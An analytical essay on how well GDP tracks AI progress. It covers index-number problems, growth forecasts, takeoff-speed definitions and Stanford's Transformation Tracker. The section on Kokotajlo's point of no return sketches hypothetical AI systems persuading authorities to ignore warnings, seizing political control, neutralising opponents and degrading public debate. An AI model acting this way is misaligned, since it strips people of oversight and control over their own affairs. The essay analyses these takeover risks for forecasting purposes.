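People spend little on a new good because it is expensive, and little on an old one because it is almost free. Consumption of a nearly free good grows explosively, but its share of spending shrinks just as fast. A year later the table looks the same but with newer goods in it, so GDP grows by 400 percent a year forever. The number is high only because of the choice of time unit. If a good took 200 years instead of one to move through the table, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year.

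Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people spend their money on new books. He thinks something like this may help explain why growth has been so steady. The mechanism resembles Horii's, in which spending also keeps moving to newer goods.

But the example doesn't show that automation would leave GDP growth unchanged. If AI made everything in this economy happen ten times as fast, goods would become free ten times as quickly and GDP would grow ten times as fast. For growth to stay the same, AI would also have to change which goods people buy or how quickly each one improves.

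Full automation might not speed up GDP growth if it also spreads research across more goods. Suppose productivity grows by 5 percent a year if all research goes into one good, and by 5/n percent if researchers divide their time equally among n goods. If AI does ten times as much research but also creates ten times as many goods, productivity in each good grows at the same rate as before, and so does GDP, even though people have ten times as many kinds of goods to choose from.

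### Why the order of inventions matters

Trammell traces these results to a more basic problem with chained real GDP. Two economies can start with the same goods and end with the same goods, yet record very different growth because they made the same improvements in a different order.

This can't happen if everyone has the same, unchanging tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that the share of spending on each good doesn't change with income. Real GDP then grows exactly as fast as a suitable measure of utility, which depends only on what people consume now. Real tastes don't meet these conditions. For example, rich people spend a smaller share of their money on basic food than poor people do.

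With the tastes in the two-good example, the order can matter a lot. Once people buy both goods, good 1's share of spending is 1/(1 + the quantity of good 2). Suppose people start with one unit of each good and end with 100 units of good 1 and 9 of good 2.

| Order | Effect of more good 1 | Effect of more good 2 | Total rise in real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 grows first | × 10 | × 5 | × 50 |
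| Good 2 grows first | × 1.6 | × 5 | × 7.9 |
| Either order, if each good always has half of spending | × 10 | × 3 | × 30 |

When good 1 grows first, it still accounts for half of spending, so a hundredfold increase raises real GDP tenfold. When it grows second, it accounts for only a tenth of spending, and the same increase adds about 60 percent. If the economy expanded by the first route and then returned to its starting point by the second, measured real GDP would end up 6.3 times higher than it began, even though the economy was producing the same goods as at the start, and even with perfect data and continuous chaining.

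Differences between people have a similar effect. Growth in a good's output counts for more if the people who like the good are rich at the time than if they are poor, because the good then has a larger weight in GDP.

Trammell and Jones say that economists have understood the problem since the 1970s but commonly ignore it. This is partly because GDP usually works well for the comparisons people make. Richer countries are generally better places to live, a boom is better than a recession, and living standards have risen along with GDP over the centuries. Trammell argues that these comparisons don't show that GDP can rank possible futures, where people may have invented different goods. If we compared two possible futures for 2046, he thinks we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

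Trammell's examples prove that the ranking can go wrong, but the claim that it often does is hard to check, because he doesn't estimate how often it happens or how large the effect has been in real economies. The examples are still a good reason not to infer from slow GDP growth that AI has changed little.

### What forecasters expect

Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI that can do most or all economic tasks arrives this century, the chance of explosive growth this century is about even. They consider any probability below 20 percent unreasonable.

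Trammell sees about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, will permanently hold GDP back before its growth rate has risen tenfold. Otherwise he expects full automation, with growth most likely peaking at between ten times and a trillion times today's rate. The range is so wide partly because it is unclear what people will buy when they are hundreds of times richer. Overall, he puts the chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate at one half.

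Most economists expect far less growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago ran from October 2025 to February 2026. (Trammell co-wrote the paper.) Respondents forecast the average annual growth of US real GDP, both overall and assuming "rapid" AI progress.

In the rapid scenario, AI can do the following by the end of 2030:

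- finish research in days, weeks or months that used to take years
- outperform every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer-service agent
- manage companies as well as highly competent chief executives
- control robots that work in any home, faster and more reliably than most people

An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary. The scenario describes what AI can do, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay its use.

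| Group | Median for 2045–49, all scenarios | Median for 2025–29, rapid | Median for 2045–49, rapid | 10th to 90th percentile for 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of very accurate predictions, and the AI experts work at AI companies or on AI policy. The last column shows the median of respondents' low and high forecasts. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. The final sample includes only 69 economists. They were younger and more often European than the economists invited, but adjusting for experience and region made little difference.

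These forecasts don't directly contradict Erdil and Besiroglu. The forecasts cover average US growth over five years and go no later than 2049, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider world output in any single year up to 2100. The survey's rapid scenario also leaves people some role in setting goals, so it falls slightly short of full automation.

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' forecasts imply that US GDP in 2050 would be only about 25 percent higher than in their overall forecast. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for a one-off gain, with an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5, automating just 10 to 15 percent of tasks would produce that increase. The economists must therefore expect either that firms will leave most of AI's abilities unused for two decades or that the gains will be much smaller than this model implies.

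The forecasters' written explanations mostly support the view that AI will be adopted slowly. They often mentioned the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, along with an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about growth came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Two people who agreed about AI's progress could therefore make very different forecasts of GDP.

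## GDP thresholds for AI milestones and the indicators proposed instead

Two of the best-known milestones in AI forecasting are rates of world GDP growth, even though forecasters disagree widely about AI's effect on GDP. Ajeya Cotra uses one to define transformative AI, and Paul Christiano uses another to distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one.

### Cotra's and Christiano's definitions

Cotra made AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to reduce the risks from transformative AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she describes transformative AI as software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. More specifically, it must speed up economic growth tenfold. An economy that doubles every 25 years grows by 2.8 percent a year, and one that doubles every 2.5 years grows by 32 percent, so her threshold is about 30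 percent a year.

The definition, as quoted in Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), only requires that the software would cause this acceleration if people used it wherever that was profitable. So world output could still be growing by 3 percent a year when transformative AI arrives, if most firms haven't adopted it yet. This suited Cotra, who wanted to forecast when developers could afford enough computing to train such a system. But it means that slow growth today can't show that AI falls short of the threshold.

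Christiano defines takeoff speed by how quickly AI's effects on the world go from modest to very large. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

| Time to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
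| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano explains in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expects weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world by then, while people who expect a fast takeoff think the world might still look fairly normal. This matters because a slow takeoff would give people some years to learn from systems that are powerful but not yet overwhelming. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

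Most of what Christiano calls a slow takeoff would be moderate under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older categories, which AI Impacts cites. For Bostrom, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Some outcomes don't fit the definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent in this debate, has said he expects growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case world output would never double in four years or in one. Whether measured output doubles in a year also depends on the index formula. In the earlier example of a good whose output rises a hundredfold in a year, the European formula gives growth of 99 percent and the American one gives 42 percent.

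### How sudden a slow takeoff can look

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a simple case in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is the sum of what people and AI produce. If AI's output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. The table also assumes that people's output grows by 3 percent a year.

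| Year | People's output | AI's output | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | 4% |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Output rises 2.2-fold over the first four years and doubles in the fifth, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet annual growth is no higher in year 1 than in an ordinary boom, and it reaches 53 percent by year 4. If AI's output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI produced about an eighth as much as people. Total output would have grown by only about a quarter in the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast.

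### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Kokotajlo objects that neither threshold marks the date that matters most. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could happen before AI does anything dramatic, for instance on the day a company deploys a system that it will later be unable to control. His argument goes roughly like this:

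1. Certain AI capabilities will speed up world growth, after a delay.
2. Certain AI capabilities will also bring about a point of no return, after a delay.
3. These may be different capabilities, and the delays may be different too.
4. Growth could therefore speed up years before the point of no return or years after it.

Suppose AI that could transform the economy arrives in year 0, but firms need eight years to build the factories and robots that use it. AI that could seize political control arrives in year 5 and needs one year to do so. The point of no return is then in year 6, two years before growth speeds up. If firms needed only three years, growth would speed up in year 3, three years before the point of no return.

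Kokotajlo describes several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

- AI gets good at politics or war while it is still expensive. A single system that costs $1 million a day could run a political faction from behind the scenes. To speed up the world economy, AI has to do many people's jobs for less than their wages.
- An AI system persuades the authorities to go on ignoring the few people who warn about it, which is much easier than taking over a country.
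- A company or government that dismisses the risks uses its AI to win the argument against its critics.
- Rival superpowers keep their best AI to themselves, so hardly any firms can buy it.
- AI persuasion damages public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on how to make AI safe.
- AI research tools improve so quickly that by the time one generation has spread through the economy, a far more dangerous one exists.

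He doesn't give probabilities for these scenarios and says that his arguments aren't conclusive. The length of the list also proves little, since one could probably list just as many ways for AI to speed up growth first. But his main claim is only that GDP is loosely connected to the point of no return, and one or two plausible scenarios are enough to support that.

He would judge takeoff speed by what the world is like in the period before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower the more warning people get from smaller AI failures, the more AI systems differ from each other, the more worried people are, the more developers share the lead, and the stranger the world has become.

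Using GDP could lead to the opposite conclusion. In one of his scenarios, companies make a lot of money from weaker AI and everyone is alarmed, but new technology takes years to spread. By the time it does, AI is so advanced that annual growth jumps from 3 to 300 percent. This takeoff is slow by his definition but fast by Christiano's. In another scenario, a government and a technology company build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output still doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year.

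### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks it was already fairly clear who would dominate the world, although the Industrial Revolution only began around 1760 and world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. He adds that conquest can be faster than economic change, since Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

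In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader argued that growth was already high by historical standards before 1700. Kokotajlo replied that his figures for world output seemed to contradict this, and that the point of no return had already passed by 1700. Someone answering him gave a modern equivalent, in which US output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in 7. An observer would begin to suspect a new kind of growth only at the end of those 7 years, after growth had averaged about 10 percent a year.

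It is unclear from the data whether growth had already sped up by 1700, because after 1500 it barely changed in Roodman's series but roughly tripled in De Long's. The comparison with AI is also loose, as Kokotajlo admits. Europeans conquered with ships and guns, while steam engines and factories raised growth later, so the order of conquest and faster growth is weak evidence about which would come first with a single technology.

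### Will useful AI come before decisive AI?

In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. Christiano thought companies would develop AI products far more quickly than earlier products, so they could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his mind.

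Companies have a strong incentive to sell useful systems before anyone has a decisive one, and so far they have. But a slow takeoff would require AI to produce far more than it does now. Raising growth in a $31 trillion economy from 3 to 19 percent would require about $5 trillion in extra output in the first year, roughly 20 times Korinek and McKelvey's figure for total AI GDP in 2025.

A GDP threshold at least leaves little room for dispute. Two forecasters can bet on whether output will double over four years before it doubles over one, but they could disagree for years about whether the world had become strange. Kokotajlo accepts that his definition lacks precise criteria, but he would rather sharpen a definition that captures what matters than use a precise one that doesn't. Christiano's definition seems to me better for scoring forecasts, though it gives poor warning, because it can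 identify a slow takeoff only after output has already doubled.

The disagreement also affects what we should infer from current growth. In 2020, people told Kokotajlo that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2032 should also give nearly a 50 percent chance to world growth of 8 percent a year by 2025. Growth in 2025 was far below 8 percent, which is strong evidence against transformative AI by 2032 if growth has to rise gradually first, but hardly any evidence if Kokotajlo is right.

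### When regulation holds growth down

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, describes the view that governments will keep AI from changing fields like housing and medicine unless it is powerful enough to overturn politics. Kokotajlo later added a similar scenario from Yudkowsky, in which regulation holds AI back until AI can get around it. GDP would show almost no effect from AI for years and then suddenly accelerate, even if AI had improved steadily. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

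Cotra's condition accounts for slow adoption, but it is unclear how it applies to regulation. If a law forbids AI doctors, one could say either that using them isn't profitable or that it would be profitable without the law.

One solution is to separate AI's economic effects from the speed of takeoff. A commenter in *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, a discussion of an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, distinguishes a slow takeoff with large economic consequences from one without them. Evidence that AI has little effect on the economy makes the first kind less likely, but it's no reason to expect a sudden jump in capability. The post about regulation adds that rules against AI in housing probably wouldn't stop people from using it for safety research. Strong AI tools could therefore affect AI risk without making many people richer.

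Growth could also stay below the thresholds without any new rules. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree with technologists that AI capability is exploding. But they expect growth in rich countries of only about 4 to 5 percent a year over the next 10 to 15 years, and consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. They contrast this with the view of Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. If Moll and Imas are right, AI could pass almost any test of capability by 2040 while growth in rich countries remains far below both thresholds.

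### Nordhaus's six tests

One could watch several parts of the economy at once instead of waiting for GDP to cross a threshold. In 2021 Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching an economic singularity, a point after which progress in information technology and AI would make growth rise rapidly, and concluded that the singularity wasn't near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists his six tests and explains why it uses only three of them.

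| Nordhaus's test | Used by Stanford? |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | No, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to get |
| Productivity growth is rising | Yes |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No, because the ratio could rise at first and fall later |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes |
| More productivity growth is missing from the accounts | Not yet, but the lab plans to use GDP-B |

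The economy passes the test of how easily capital can replace labour only if the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, and most of the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are below one. The elasticity could rise as AI improves, but economists would need some years of data to detect the increase.

### Stanford's tracker

The lab adds further measures, for a total of 12 indicators of explosive growth driven by AI. It has renamed the page from the Takeoff Tracker to the Transformation Tracker. The table compares the June 2026 results with the 1 July update.

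| Indicator | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Strong |
| Capital share in electronics, suppliers included | Neutral | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Neutral |
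| Information equipment's share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
| Software's share of software and research assets | Mild | Mild |
| Software and research's share of business assets | Strong | Strong |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Mild |

In June, seven indicators were neutral, three mild and two strong. In July, six were neutral, four mild and two strong. Both times the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation, and output growth was around its historical average.

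Capital shares that include suppliers measure how much of the spending on a product goes to owners of capital anywhere in its supply chain. In the earlier bread example, capital gets $10 of the bakery's $70 of value added, or 14 percent. Counting the mill and the farm too, it gets about $36 of the $200 that households spend on bread, or about 18 percent. If machines made electronics without human labor, including the parts and the machines themselves, all the spending on electronics would go to capital. This measure comes closest to testing for robots that build robots, and so far there is no sign of them. The share in electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is lower than it was earlier this century.

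The tracker classifies each indicator in five steps:

1. It converts shares such as the capital share to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. A share of 40 percent becomes log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41.
2. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model lets random deviations from the trend persist for some time.
3. It simulates many alternative histories from this model and fits a new trend to each, because the true trend is uncertain.
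4. It simulates each history forward from 2019, centred on the trend's level in 2010. In other words, it assumes that the trend has been flat since 2010.
5. It compares the indicator's average over one year with these simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th is mild. At or below the 20th percentile, the evidence is contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

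Some indicators will appear to show evidence by chance. If nothing had really changed since 2010, each would have a 20 percent chance of reaching the 80th percentile, so we would expect 2.4 of the 12 to do so. In July, six did. The chance of at least six would be only about 2 percent if the indicators were independent, but several overlap. For example, two of them include software, and economy-wide productivity affects three.

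### Strong evidence without AI

The two indicators with strong evidence are the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab says both are continuing long upward trends. The tracker compares them with a trend that stops in 2010, so an indicator can reach the strong category just by continuing its long rise.

Suppose an indicator rises by 0.3 percentage points every year from 1997 and rarely strays more than a point from its trend. By 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 level and well beyond the 95th percentile, even though nothing unusual has happened. If the tracker extended the old trend, the result would be neutral. The lab deliberately chose not to do this because it wanted to count the persistence of such trends as evidence. That choice makes sense for judging how close the economy is to running on capital alone, but the result can't show that AI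 has moved the economy any closer.

Many things besides AI can raise the capital share. The free software in the bakery example raised capital's share of the bakery's value added from 14 to 29 percent without changing GDP. But if a competitor had closed and the bakery had raised its prices enough to bring in $10 more, its value added would have been $80 and capital's share 25 percent without any automation. Across the economy, weaker unions, less competition or moving labour-intensive work abroad could also raise capital's share.

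The capital share could also fall while AI improves, as in Jones and Tonetti's hypothetical where machines get better at their old tasks but never take over new ones.

The share of software and research can rise because drug companies do more research or because firms need fewer factories. Information equipment's share of business equipment is similarly ambiguous. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), it fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered to its level in the early 2000s, when the economy wasn't close to explosive growth. This share also depends on current prices, so more expensive chips raise it even if firms have no more of them.

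### How the alternatives compare

None of the indicators in this table is at once hard to game, quick to respond to AI and largely free of other causes.

| Indicator | Hard to game | Responds early | Few other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Yes | No | No |
| Real interest rates | Yes | Yes, if investors see it coming | No |
| Capital share | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Electricity use | Mostly | Yes, once data centres run | No |
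| Capability tests | No | Yes | Mostly |

Real interest rates can respond years before GDP because they depend on what people expect. The Stanford page credits Chow and colleagues with formalising this argument. A standard version is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + θ × expected income growth

θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. People who think they may soon be dead have little reason to save either.

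Suppose θ is 1 and investors see a 10 percent chance that incomes will grow by 30 percent a year over the next decade, and otherwise expect growth of 2 percent a year. In the boom, they would be about 14 times as rich after ten years, so the fixed payment from a government bond would hardly matter to them. The chance of a boom lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 9 percent, which raises its annual yield by about 1 percentage point. A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the decade has almost the same effect, because nobody would be left to collect the payment.

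Interest rates could therefore provide a warning even in Kokotajlo's scenarios, in which GDP does not. In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used interest rates to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether safe or dangerous, within 30 years. But interest rates measure investors' beliefs about AI rather than AI progress, so they are a useful indicator only if investors are well informed.

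Rates also move for many other reasons. The National Memo reported a one-point rise in long-term rates, about what the example predicts, but judged that AI probably didn't explain most of it. AI companies can also raise rates by borrowing heavily to build data centres, even if no one expects explosive growth. Stanford's tracker, which uses yields on inflation-protected bonds, showed that real rates were elevated but not clearly outside their historical range.

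Electricity use is easier to link to AI because data centres need so much electricity. If they used 5 percent of a country's electricity and their use grew by 20 percent a year, they would add one percentage point to the annual growth in the country's electricity use. But electric cars, hot summers and new factories also increase electricity use, and a data centre uses just as much whether or not its programs are useful. Electricity use is also a poor measure of how good the AI is. By Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, US computing capacity for AI roughly tripled in 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew 24-fold.

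The forum post on regulation raises the question of which statistic would have shown computers replacing typists. Employment by occupation is an obvious answer. Using payroll records from 25,000 firms, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, it grew in both groups of occupations, by 1.1 and 2 percent a year respectively. These figures can show changes that are not visible in GDP, but causes other than AI are hard to rule out. One study that the lab cites attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work.

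### Capability beside US growth

Capability tests are the only alternative that measures AI directly. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, bases its forecasts partly on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. This milestone doesn't depend on GDP, but outsiders may find it hard to tell when AI has reached it, because no company will actually have to make that choice.

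Tests also run out of difficult questions. METR said in May 2026 that its results were unreliable for tasks that take people longer than 16 hours. Epoch AI partly avoids this problem by combining many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which can keep rising after models reach the top score on one of them. AI companies can still train their models to do well on the kinds of questions in the tests, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more useful work.

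Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the best model's score as 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, lists a score of 167 in September 2026. The scale has no natural zero, so a score one-third higher doesn't mean that AI became a third more capable, but the change in speed is informative. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

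US output did not change comparably. BEA's latest growth estimates for the first quarter of 2025 through the third quarter of 2026 average about 2.5 percent a year. Exame's *IA ainda não mostra ganhos claros fora das gigantes, diz consultoria* (2026) cites a San Francisco Fed analysis that found output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent in 2005–2022. By mid-2026, output per hour was about 3 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate.

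Someone who saw only these economic figures couldn't tell whether the best AI in 2026 was far better than GPT-4 or exactly the same. GDP growth was therefore a poor measure of capability over these three and a half years. The comparison doesn't explain why output responded so little, which could be due to slow adoption, weak links or tests that don't reflect useful work. It also doesn't show whether Kokotajlo or Christiano is right, because both would expect capability to rise before GDP does.

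AI may have contributed to the faster productivity growth. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued that firms were starting to benefit from earlier investments in AI, as the J-curve predicts. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he estimated productivity growth of about 2.7 percent in 2025 and cited GDP growth of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. But BEA's estimates for that quarter were all 1.4 percent or lower. His lab's tracker showed no break in productivity growth that summer.

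Federal Reserve economists see little economic effect from AI so far. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026), which tracks AI's capability and cost alongside output and employment, found limited signs of a broad transformation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had little effect on productivity growth so far, and think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The timing supports this explanation, since the faster growth in the San Francisco Fed's figures begins in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old.
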